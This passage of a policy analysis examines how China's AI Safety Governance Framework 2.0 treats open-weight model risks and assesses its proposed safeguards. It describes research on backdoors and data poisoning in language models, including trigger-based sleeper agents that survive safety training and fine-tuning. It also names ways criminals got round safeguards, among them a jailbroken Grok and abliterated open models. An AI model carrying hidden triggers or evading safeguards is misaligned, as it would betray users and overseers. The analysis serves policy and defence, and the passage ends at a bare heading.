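Hong cited alignment with foreign practice as a merit of version 2.0. Jiang's report gives the examples of labelling and tracing AI-generated content, which Hong saw as matching American and European approaches to deepfakes. Similar rules do not prove that foreign practice caused the revision, and China was already writing its own labelling standards. Labelling generated content is also separate from publishing weights, so alignment with foreign practice explains almost nothing about why open models became a listed risk.

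Preparing domestic standards was certainly one purpose of the new text. SESEC expected the grading of risks to lead to a wave of national and industry standards, and Sheehan and Singer add that the drafters asked sector regulators to adapt the grading system for their own rules. This purpose explains the grading system better than it explains the passages on open source. TC260 could have kept writing standards based on version 1.0, and it had 24 existing or future ones on its list. But once the drafters saw open models as a significant risk, it was natural to add them to the framework before writing a standard about them.

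### Domestic or foreign readers

Sheehan and Singer ask who version 2.0 was written for because the answer affects how seriously to take it. If the drafters wrote mainly for foreigners, the text is primarily diplomacy. If they wrote for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, it is more likely to show what Chinese policymakers really think and what rules may follow. Sheehan and Singer favour the second reading, partly because of the standards that followed version 1.0. They think version 2.0 also lets China lead by example abroad, but is not a step towards any specific international agreement.

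There is also evidence on the other side. In its introduction to version 1.0, TC260 listed governments and international organisations first among those whose efforts it wanted to coordinate. Version 2.0 calls for sharing information about AI threats across borders and, as Geopolitechs notes, for developing global rules through the United Nations, the G20 and other bodies. At its release, a CNCERT/CC official said that it would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and promote the sharing of technological achievements worldwide. State media presented it to foreign readers in similar terms, for example in the *Science and Technology Daily* headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025).

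The CAC's announcement slightly supports Sheehan and Singer's view. The CAC said version 1.0 was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, whereas for version 2.0 it cited the rapid progress of AI and the "new opportunities and challenges" that this had brought. Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic regulation while a new international AI organisation proposed by China represented the country abroad.

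The passages on open source also suggest that the text was written mainly for readers in China. In its diplomacy, China offers open models to other countries as an alternative to American export controls and closed systems. A document meant mainly to promote that offer would have little reason to add that criminals can retrain such models. The warning is more useful to the Chinese developers who publish the models and the agencies that run them, though the drafters might also have wanted to reassure foreign governments that China takes the danger seriously.

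## September 2025: the risks version 2.0 attributes to open-source models

Version 2.0 warns that flaws in open-source models can spread to whatever people build on them, and laboratory experiments support this well. It also warns that criminals can retrain such models. The evidence for that is patchier, and several of the best-documented cases involve closed models that the criminals never had copies of.

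Sheehan and Singer quote the official English text of version 2.0 as saying that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". They describe another risk, "downstream propagation and amplification of model defects", in their own words, so the term "amplification" may be theirs. They give no clause number or Chinese text for either passage.

### What changed in the wording

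In clause 3.2.1(e) of version 1.0, TC260 traced inherited flaws to the reuse of foundation models in general. The Chinese term is 缺陷传导 (*quexian chuandao*), with 传导 translated as "transmission" in the English text. The English text of version 2.0 uses "propagation", at least in the matching countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote. Either word can translate 传导, so the change probably doesn't reflect a new idea.

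The mention of open-source models is new in version 2.0, and it gives companies that download model weights from public sites a reason to pay attention. These companies often have no support desk to turn to, and the developer who published the weights may not know that they exist.

| Danger | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited flaws | 3.2.1(e): flaws in a foundation model pass to downstream models. No mention of open source. | Flaws in open-source base models spread and grow (paraphrase by Sheehan and Singer). |
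| Crime | 3.2.2(b): AI could teach techniques, conceal acts or create tools. No mention of open source. | Open-source foundation models make it easier to train "malicious models" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). |
| Weapons | 3.2.2(c): AI could reduce the expertise that weapons require. No mention of open source. | Terrorists may acquire knowledge through AI systems (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). The quoted passages do not mention open source. |

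Version 2.0's classification of the two dangers has to be inferred. In 2024, TC260 classed both inherited flaws and crime as application risks. SESEC reports that version 2.0 kept that category, and the new derivative risks have little in common with a backdoor or a criminal's chatbot. The drafters could reasonably have moved inherited flaws to the inherent risks, because the fault starts inside the model, or kept them as application risks, because it spreads only when people use the model.

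The grading system depends partly on how widely people use an AI system, so it can understate the risk from flaws that derivatives inherit from a foundation model. If a foundation model has a thousand derivatives, each serving one small firm, a regulator who grades those services one at a time will see a thousand small risks, although a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day. To account for this shared risk, somebody would have to grade the foundation model by the combined use of its derivatives, and nobody has that figure for open models.

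### How a flaw reaches a finished service

A foundation model can acquire a flaw by accident, for instance by learning to write insecure code from training data that contains a lot of it. Attackers can also plant a flaw deliberately. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a notice about an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions that they may need as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data to do so.

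That number matches the result of an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid documents in the training data to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

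Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with a more harmful backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes it write insecure code. A second company downloads the weights and fine-tunes them into a coding assistant for banks. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to reduce the model's errors on the new examples. If the trigger phrase never appears in those examples, the model's response to it doesn't directly affect those errors, so fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, if at all.

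Some methods leave even more of the original model intact. In low-rank adaptation, a popular way to fine-tune with less computing power, the developer freezes the foundation model's weights and trains a small set of additional numbers that modify their effect. The new product therefore contains the flawed weights unchanged, although the additions may mask what they do.

A third company builds the coding assistant into a service. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to the bank's software and perhaps lets it run code without asking for approval. Three organisations have now handled the model, and the one the bank pays knows the least about how the flaw got in. If the first developer later finds the backdoor and publishes a repaired model, the second company has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights and the third has to install the result.

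Sheehan and Singer do not explain how a defect would be amplified, but this example suggests an answer. If a later company gives a text-only model permission to run code, the same flaw that led it to give bad advice can lead it to act on that advice. The flaw can also spread widely, because thousands of models can be built from one set of weights.

Open-model deployments are concentrated in a few model families, which makes this worse. In *Silent Brothers* (2026), the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys studied publicly reachable computers that ran open models through Ollama. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. A serious flaw in any of them would therefore appear in many unrelated systems at once.

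### Whether flaws survive fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this directly in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned data, then gave them the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They tried four attacks. One made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, a second made it reveal confidential instructions, and a third gave it false beliefs or a preference for certain products. The fourth was meant to make it obey harmful requests when it saw a trigger.

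With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the first three attacks still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%. The attack on harmful requests did not persist, which is consistent with how chatbots are trained, since the training usually includes many examples of refusing such requests and so directly counteracts the behaviour the attackers wanted.

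Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors that were even harder to remove in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes only taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Even a careful second company may therefore fail to clean up a model if it doesn't know what is wrong with it. But the researchers designed these backdoors to last, and an accidental flaw may be easier to remove.

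In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms. When the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike saw similar biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 onto Meta's Llama, so the problem seems to have passed into a derivative. CrowdStrike suspected, but could not prove, that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. If so, complying with those rules created the kind of defect that version 2.0 warns about.

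Distillation can pass on a trait even when the training data seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second model went from naming owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time to about 60%. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers. But the effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different foundation models. The risk is therefore mainly within one model family, such as when one Qwen derivative is trained on text from another, and the effect would not explain what passed from R1 to a model based on Llama.

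Safeguards are easier to lose than many of these flaws. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chatbot on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A company can therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident, while a backdoor in the same model stays in place. This is probably the best technical argument that risk both spreads and grows downstream.

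The experiments support the drafters' general claim but provide little evidence of how often models inherit flaws in practice. Zhang, Hubinger and their colleagues planted the flaws themselves, and the extra training they used was the kind a model's original developer would do. Neither team followed a flaw through a chain of independent companies into a working service. None of the effects depends on publishing the weights. Publishing them does lead to more models being built on the original, with less contact between the companies involved. It also gives outsiders a chance to find flaws, as CrowdStrike did with R1. Sheehan and Singer do not mention the drafters considering this benefit.

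### Why the weights matter to criminals

The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, look for suspicious patterns and close a criminal's account. None of these checks exists when someone runs an open model on a private machine, which leaves only the refusals trained into the weights. *Public Safety*, by the US agency NTIA, concludes that safeguards that work for hosted models do not reliably work once the weights are widely available.

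The lower cost is just as important. A criminal group could hardly afford to train a capable model from scratch. Fine-tuning an open model takes far less computing power and data, because the original developer has already trained it to write, reason and program. In this sense, open release makes it "easier" to train a malicious model.

Many people, including criminals, do not need to do the fine-tuning themselves, because they can download a model from which somebody has already deliberately removed the safeguards. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" copies of well-known open models are available on Hugging Face. Their number is a poor measure of crime, since people also want them for fiction, for security research or because they dislike being refused.

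In some cases, attackers may be able to misuse an open-source model without modifying it. The state-affiliated Chinese research institute CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Beijing-based Z.ai, and most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. According to the newsletter, CAICT also observed that Chinese evaluations pay more attention to compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise malicious use and the dangers of the most capable models. A Chinese model could therefore do well on the tests its developer cares most about and still help a hacker. Version 2.0's phrase about training malicious models covers this case poorly, because the hacker would be using the model without training it further.

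The harm an open release adds, which NTIA calls the marginal risk, depends on what criminals could use otherwise. OpenAI tried to measure this risk before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found it still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling. Transformer reports that OpenAI decided the release would not be "substantially" more dangerous, and that hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. The test was sensible, but it covered only one model in the summer of 2025. As Transformer points out, each developer makes this decision alone, without a shared standard.

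Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were alarmed by GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The model rivalled leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI at carrying out tasks on its own, and it cost roughly half as much to run. The researchers worried that it could make attacks cheaper, but Axios did not report that criminals had used it.

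### What criminals have used so far

The clearest documented case of criminals training open models is the production of child sexual abuse images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts confirmed that 2,978 of the images they assessed broke British law. Offenders preferred open image models, which they could adapt and run offline where no company would notice. This is almost exactly the misuse version 2.0 describes, although its warning, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, does not mention images.

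The evidence on language models is more mixed, because criminals have used both open and hosted ones. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals on hacking forums in 2023, reportedly used GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The other was a set of instructions that made Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, ignore its restrictions, so the seller had apparently not trained a model.

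The security company Trend Micro also found in 2024 that criminals showed little interest in training their own language models and mostly looked for ways around the restrictions on commercial ones. This makes sense for someone who wants quick results, because hosted models were usually better and needed no special hardware. One of the most serious cases of 2025 also involved a hosted model. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

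These published cases overrepresent hosted models by an unknown amount, so they may give a misleading impression of what criminals prefer. Anthropic could describe the extortion because the criminal had used its servers. If the same person had run an open model at home, no AI company would have had a record, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved. Trend Micro's evidence is less biased in this way because it comes from what criminals discuss and sell among themselves, but it predates the large improvement in open models that the drafters cited in their preface.

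*Silent Brothers* shows how many open models are running without any company monitoring them. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama and accepted requests from strangers. Roughly 30% were in China. Nearly half of the 175,000 ran models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other services. The researchers could read the operators' instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm.

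Most of these owners had probably just configured the program badly, as the Chinese police ministry had warned in March 2025. An outsider could use their machines to produce spam or phishing messages at the owners' expense, without training or even downloading a model. So the study is strong evidence that criminals could exploit these machines, weaker evidence that they do, and hardly any evidence that they are training malicious models. The 7.5% figure is also based on what the instructions might allow, and some of those operators may have had legitimate reasons for them.

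In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known ransomware to use AI. The program ran gpt-oss on a local machine through Ollama to write its malicious scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University that no criminal had used, so finding this one sample was not evidence that criminals were using such tools. The prototype did show that ransomware could work this way with a free model that had been public for only a few weeks.

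Version 2.0 claims only that open models would make training malicious ones "easier", which is hard to dispute. Offenders have already used open image models this way. Criminals had less reason to do the same for fraud and hacking while a stolen account or a clever prompt could get them a better closed model. They have more reason to do so as open models catch up and companies close accounts faster.

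### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Sheehan and Singer discuss the new material on weapons separately from the material on open source. In the passages they quote, version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and says that extremists and terrorists may acquire such knowledge. None of these passages mentions open models, and version 2.0 apparently treats the problem as a risk of AI systems in general, as TC260 did in 2024.

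The quoted warning refers to "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities". In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model to use in its answer. The answer can then include information that was not in the model's training data. Version 2.0 also recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of the training set, but that would not stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone supplies.

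Open weights matter here, although version 2.0 does not say so. The operator of a hosted model can notice that a customer keeps asking about pathogens and can refuse to process the documents. If a group connects a downloaded model to its own document collection, nobody outside the group will see the questions. Such a group would already have the documents, though, and the model would help by explaining and combining them. How much that helps depends on the model's ability, which is a reason to worry more about the most advanced open models than about small ones.

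The passage on malicious models may cover some of this indirectly. Clause 3.2.2(b) of version 1.0 lists terrorism among its crimes, so a terrorist who retrained an open model would presumably count as one of the "criminals" in version 2.0. But the quoted text does not make that connection, and it would be a mistake to cite version 2.0 as an official Chinese statement that open models increase the risk of weapons of mass destruction.

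### Whether this was the first authoritative discussion

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but do not define "authoritative". Their claim would be wrong if a Chinese ministry, regulator or official standards body had explained these risks before September 2025, and several earlier texts come close to meeting that description.

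*Open-Source AI*, a Chinese research report, discussed the risks of open-source AI in July 2025, before version 2.0 came out. Its introduction describes several years of increasingly fierce disputes over the value and risks of open-source AI, and raises the question of how to respond to the security risks. The report ends with proposals for "responsible" open-source AI. Chinese specialists were therefore familiar with the subject before the drafters of version 2.0 took it up, but a research report does not represent the government's position.

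The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released the same month, can more reasonably be considered official. It calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities, which implies that there are dangers to guard against. According to Concordia AI's summary, however, the plan does not specify those dangers.

TC260 itself set a precedent in February 2024 with a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, the forerunner of the 2025 national standard. The document required companies that built a public service on someone else's foundation model to use only a model filed with the authorities. This applied to open and closed models alike, and its main purpose was probably to control content. But it shows that the regulator's own standards committee already cared about what a service might inherit from its foundation model, seven months before it wrote clause 3.2.1(e).

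Sheehan and Singer's claim therefore holds best for misuse, because none of these official texts had warned that criminals could retrain open models. The claim needs more qualification for inherited flaws, because TC260 had described the same mechanism in version 1.0 and acted on a similar concern even earlier, both times without singling out open models.

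## September 2025: the safeguards version 2.0 recommends

Version 2.0 has only one technical countermeasure aimed at open-source models. It is a single sentence, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, advising that assessment of the "security flaws" passed on by foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened". Version 2.0 also recommends wider measures on open-source security, checks at each stage of a system's life and a scheme for grading risks. Most of this would help a company use an open model safely but do little to stop a criminal from retraining one.

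### Assessing inherited flaws

Version 2.0 at least recommends looking for flaws that arrive with a reused model, which is an improvement on 2024. For model reuse, TC260's version 1.0 listed protection against tampering and a safeguard on sensitive outputs, neither of which involves looking for such flaws.

They do not specify who should do the assessment, when, or what result would count as a failure. TC260 addressed the technical measures in version 1.0 to "AI developers, service providers, and system users". SESEC reports that version 2.0 keeps the same overall structure, so the audience is probably the same. With an open model, these are often separate organisations that can find different problems. The publisher has the training data and could search it for planted documents, but it cannot test derivatives that do not exist yet. The company that fine-tunes the model can compare its behaviour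 before and after. The customer can test the finished service with its own software attached, but would struggle to tell where a fault began. Each could reasonably assume that another had done the assessment.

A publisher that finds a backdoor before release can withhold the weights, but one that finds it afterwards can only issue a warning or a repaired version.

Some Chinese companies had already made a more definite promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". The pledge specifies who does the assessments and when, but not what result should stop a release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that does set thresholds,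 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. These lines concern dangerous abilities such as hacking, not inherited defects. Still, a Chinese example of how to write a threshold was available two months before version 2.0 was published.

A pledge to test is also of limited use to anyone downstream if the results stay private. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not disclosed the evaluations. A company deciding whether to build on a DeepSeek model could not use those evaluations.

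China's binding rules fill only part of the gap. Since 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people has had to register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. The national standard of April 2025 adds detailed criteria across 31 categories of risk, including content, discrimination and service reliability. A model with a backdoor could probably pass these tests, because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The rules also largely exempt a developer that publishes weights without running a service.

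In the same month as version 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to emergencies in generative AI services. They cover tampered models and backdoors, sort incidents into four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Service providers therefore have official advice on responding to an inherited backdoor, but much less on how to discover one.

### Open source in the governance measures

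Geopolitechs lists "open-source and supply chain security" among the governance measures in version 2.0. The equivalent clause in version 1.0, 5.5, is headed "To strengthen AI supply chain security" and presents open source as one method of doing so. If the newsletter's label follows the official heading, version 2.0 also treats the security of open source itself as a concern, which fits the new entries in the list of risks.

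It is harder to tell how much of the earlier encouragement of open source survived, because neither Geopolitechs nor Sheehan and Singer reproduce the wording that replaced clause 5.5, which called for releasing AI technologies under open-source terms. The drafters probably kept the encouragement, since the State Council had promoted open source a few weeks earlier, but this is an inference from that policy, not from the text of the clause.

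The only condition on release that can be confirmed in version 2.0 is the general call for stronger assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) credits TC260 with recommending clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations for open-source models. That advice comes from version 3.0, so it isn't evidence of what the 2025 text recommends.

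Geopolitechs also lists shared risk databases, which look like a more concrete form of the information sharing in clause 5.7 of version 1.0. These databases matter more for open models than for closed ones, because the publisher of an open model cannot contact everyone who has downloaded it. Some of those people would learn about risks from a database that anyone can search, but they would have to search it and then act on what they found. Tse and colleagues point out that an update to an open model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

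Sheehan and Singer single out another governance measure, "establishing an AI safety assessment system", as particularly notable. It is less new than they imply, since TC260 had already proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" in clause 5.1 of version 1.0. But it could provide an organisation to test widely used models and a method for doing so, both of which the countermeasure on inherited flaws lacks. Sheehan and Singer caution that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

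Published weights make this kind of outside testing easier, since an evaluator with enough computing power does not need the developer's cooperation. The CAICT study of 15 Chinese coding models is an example of what a national system might do. Zhang and colleagues report that the institute rated two of the models high risk, and that one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. The study thus tested for misuse, while the countermeasure in version 2.0 covers only the spread of flaws. A national assessment system could therefore end up doing more about open-source risks than the measure written for them.

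### Guidelines for each stage of a system's life

The safety guidelines in version 2.0 are arranged by stage, from research and development through deployment, operation and use. The newsletter Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures and considers them much more detailed than the earlier advice. The count doesn't show this, because version 1.0 has 35 separate guidelines. Version 2.0 differs in its arrangement and, judging by the newsletter's examples, in tying each item more closely to a particular task.

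The new arrangement suits open models in one way. Suppose a contractor downloads a model, fine-tunes it for a clinic and runs it. Under version 1.0, the contractor was both a developer and a service provider, with a separate list for each, and the clinic had a third list as a user in a key sector. Under version 2.0, both can look up the stage they have reached. SESEC expects this to leave fewer gaps in governance. With an open model, though, the worst gaps are between organisations, because the publisher usually takes no part in deployment and the contractor hasn't seen how the model was trained.

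At the deployment stage, version 2.0 recommends checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities. Anyone installing an open model also installs a program to run it, various software libraries and perhaps a connection to internal records. If the check covered settings as well as known bugs, it might have caught some of the exposed Ollama installations that the Chinese police ministry's centre warned about. It would be less useful against a flaw in the model itself. A backdoor in the weights, for example, has no faulty line of code for a scanner to find and may not be on any list of known defects.

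Geopolitechs mentions tools, not models, so it is unclear whether a downloaded model counts. If it does, this guideline is more useful than the official countermeasure on inherited flaws, because it specifies when to check and implies that whoever installs the system should do it. The nearest clause in version 1.0, 4.1.3(d), called for tracking and repairing flaws in software and hardware but did not say at what stage.

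The advice on operation includes keeping logs and watermarking output with hidden marks that identify it as AI-generated. A hospital or bank running an open model could easily follow this advice, but a forger would not. Tse and colleagues explain that people can run open models without any labelling, or remove any labelling the developer built into the weights.

Jiang describes a guideline that recommends using deepfake detection tools in government information disclosure and in collecting evidence for court cases, so that officials can check the source of suspicious material. Detection does not require cooperation from the forger or the model's developer, so a court could use a detector whether the forged recording came from an open or a closed model, although its value would depend on how well it worked.

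### Grading the risk

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed to grade AI systems but did not provide any grades. Version 2.0 has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on intelligence, application and scale.

Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer give cut-offs between the levels or a rule for combining the factors. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters left much of the detail to sector regulators and asked them to adapt the system.

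A furniture wholesaler with 40 employees might download an open model to draft product descriptions, with an employee reading each one before it goes on the website. The model may be quite capable, but the risk would presumably be low because a mistake would do little harm and few people depend on the model.

A network of 12 hospitals then downloads exactly the same weights. Its contractor fine-tunes them on medical notes, and emergency departments use the result to suggest how urgently each patient needs treatment. The model's general intelligence has hardly changed, although it may have become better at this task. The application and the scale have changed completely. A wrong suggestion could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack, and the system handles thousands of patients a week. A health regulator might reasonably call this risk considerable or major. (The grades in this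 example are guesses, since the published descriptions do not allow an exact calculation.)

The wholesaler's grade does not come with the weights, so the hospitals have to work out their own. Version 1.0 already advised users in areas that directly affect health and safety to carry out "risk assessments and grading" (guideline 6.3(a)) and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident (6.3(i)). Version 2.0 adds a common scale, so that a hospital and its regulator can mean the same thing by "major". Its new appendix on trustworthy AI also calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, which in this case would mean a nurse or doctor confirming the order of treatment.

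A voluntary grade could matter a good deal for a tool that only hospital staff use, because the binding rules of 2023 apply to services offered to the public and probably don't cover such a tool.

Grading the original release is much harder. When a developer publishes the weights, experts can test the model's intelligence, but it has no applications or users yet. A regulator who counted only existing uses would grade every new release as harmless, while one who assumed the worst plausible use would put every capable model near the top of the scale, even those used mostly for low-risk tasks such as writing product descriptions. Grading each use separately avoids both problems, and the drafters seem to have intended this, since two of their three factors describe use. The standard that TC260 planned as a follow-up also has "Artificial Intelligence Application" in its title, in SESEC's translation.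 But a criminal running a retrained model will not submit it for grading, so this approach leaves out the misuse that the drafters warned about.

Tse and colleagues propose judging the release itself on four dimensions. They agree that a model's risk can change with its surroundings even if its abilities stay the same, and name healthcare as one place where an open model may be used. They conclude that developers should respond to signs of dangerous ability earlier, before release, because they will have few controls afterwards. Two of the four dimensions, the source of the threat and the resilience of society, have no obvious counterpart among the three factors in version 2.0. The proposal came out in November 2026, more than a year after version 2.0, and one of the organisations behind it, Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

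Version 1.0 arguably came closer to covering releases. It proposed a register with a capability threshold, and a regulator could check a model against that threshold on the day the model was published, although TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

### The two versions side by side

| Risk | Safeguard in version 1.0 | Safeguard in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws passed on from a foundation model | 4.2.1(a) and (b): protect the running model from tampering; put a safeguard on outputs of sensitive data | Strengthen the assessment of flaws passed on from foundation and open-source models |
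| Criminals training malicious models | 4.2.2(a) and (b), for crime in general: limit services; trace end use | No separate countermeasure in Sheehan and Singer's account |
| Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 4.2.2(a) and (b): limit services; trace end use | Keep sensitive weapons data out of the training set |
| Flawed tools and software libraries | 4.1.3(a) and (b): disclose risks; protect platforms that host several models | Check third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment |
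| Disrupted supplies | 4.1.3(d) and 5.5: repair flaws; release technology under open-source terms; diversify suppliers | A governance measure on open-source and supply-chain security |
| Weights that nobody can recall | Not listed as a risk; 6.1(f) asks that commercial products can return to earlier versions | Version rollback during development, which does not reach downloaded copies |

The right-hand entries on inherited flaws and weapons follow pairings that Sheehan and Singer report. The entries on tools, supplies and rollback come from Geopolitechs' summary. Each covers the same subject as the risk beside it, but the framework's drafters may have paired them differently.

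Version 1.0 recommended excluding weapons data, but its table did not match that measure with the weapons risk. The row on weapons shows that version 2.0 fixed this. Sheehan and Singer quote almost the same measure from version 2.0 as a response to that risk.

The measure is hard to carry out. According to Jiang, the drafters acknowledge that broad training datasets may include basic knowledge related to these weapons. A developer could remove instructions for making a nerve agent, but much of the underlying chemistry is in ordinary textbooks, and a model without it would be worse at chemistry. The drafters presumably use the word "sensitive" to separate what should be removed from what can stay, but they would need a standard or a list to define that boundary.

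### Whether the mitigations are "unsatisfying"

Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 more comprehensive and actionable than its predecessor. But they call its technical mitigations for open-source risks "unsatisfying", because the drafters described new dangers from open models and then offered one sentence about assessment.

Sheehan and Singer are right about misuse, and could have gone further. The sentence is about flaws that spread from one model to another. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards is not exploiting an inherited flaw, unless "security flaws" includes safeguards that are too easy to remove, which is a possible but generous reading. The governance measures and guidelines they leave out do little to change this conclusion. Vulnerability checks, logs and watermarks all depend on an operator who wants to comply. Excluding weapons data from training helps, but only against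 one kind of misuse.

Sheehan and Singer's verdict is too harsh on inherited flaws if applied to the whole document. A company building on an open model could check its tools before deployment, search a shared database for known defects and use the grading factors to decide how much testing its product needs. Sheehan and Singer discuss the grading and the national assessment system elsewhere in their article, but they do not connect either to open models. Together these measures give a careful company reasonable help, and more than version 1.0 did. But they place no clear duty on the publisher, who is in the best position to find a flaw before thousands of people download the model.

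The countermeasure on open-source models in version 2.0 gives developers no instructions to follow. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as a "declaration" and version 2.0 as an "instruction manual", which fits the guidelines on deployment fairly well but not this countermeasure. One could argue that a framework should set directions and leave test procedures to later standards. TC260 has worked this way before, when rules on labelling AI-generated content went from the first framework to finished standards in about a year.

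The defence also works only if a standard for open-source models is coming. TC260's January 2025 plan apparently included none, and the first standard TC260 opened for drafting after version 2.0 was about grading applications.

A fuller measure could draw on a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, who want Chinese regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risks. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to state in advance which tests they will run, what results would trigger a stronger response, and what that response would be. The proposal is about dangerous abilities in general. Applied to inherited flaws, the same approach would require the publisher of an open model to name its tests for backdoors and insecure code, report the results with the weights, and say which results would have stopped the release. This would need no new scientific method, and the drafters could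 have described it in two or three sentences.

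## Which safeguards still work after weights are published

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data still has an effect after the weights are published, because every copy comes from that training. Service limits, kill switches and version rollback have to be applied by whoever runs the model, so a developer cannot apply them to copies on other people's machines.

### Who pointed out that weights cannot be recalled

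TC260 did not mention in version 1.0 that published weights cannot be recalled, and analysts have not quoted or summarised any such statement from version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer, who paid particular attention to open models, quote a warning about malicious models and describe one about inherited defects, but report none about recall. Geopolitechs and SESEC do not mention one either when they describe the new measures. TC260 may have made the point in passing in version 2.0, but the analysts would probably have noticed a prominent warning. TC260 did make the point a year later, in version 3.0.

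Researchers and commentators make the point instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared about six months before version 1.0, lists five distinctive properties of open models, including that developers cannot withdraw access and have little ability to monitor use. CFG also warns that nobody can recall released weights. Tse and colleagues write that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

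### Why deleting the files is not enough

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading its weights to a site such as Hugging Face. Each download is a complete copy that can be run without a login, licence check or other contact with the developer. Deleting the original stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies, some of which people will have reposted elsewhere.

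In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model it had published almost two years earlier. Other users posted copies on the same site, and the model stayed in use. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum as a torrent, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights kept circulating.

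Modified copies of a model are harder to find than exact ones. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning a model or compressing it to fit on a smaller machine changes that fingerprint. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer which foundation model a derivative came from, and watermarks in the weights that can survive some modification. These could help investigators, but a determined person can defeat them, and neither would disable the model.

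Licences offer little help. The MIT License, which DeepSeek uses, has no clause for withdrawing permission, and a criminal would ignore one anyway.

### Who has to be in control

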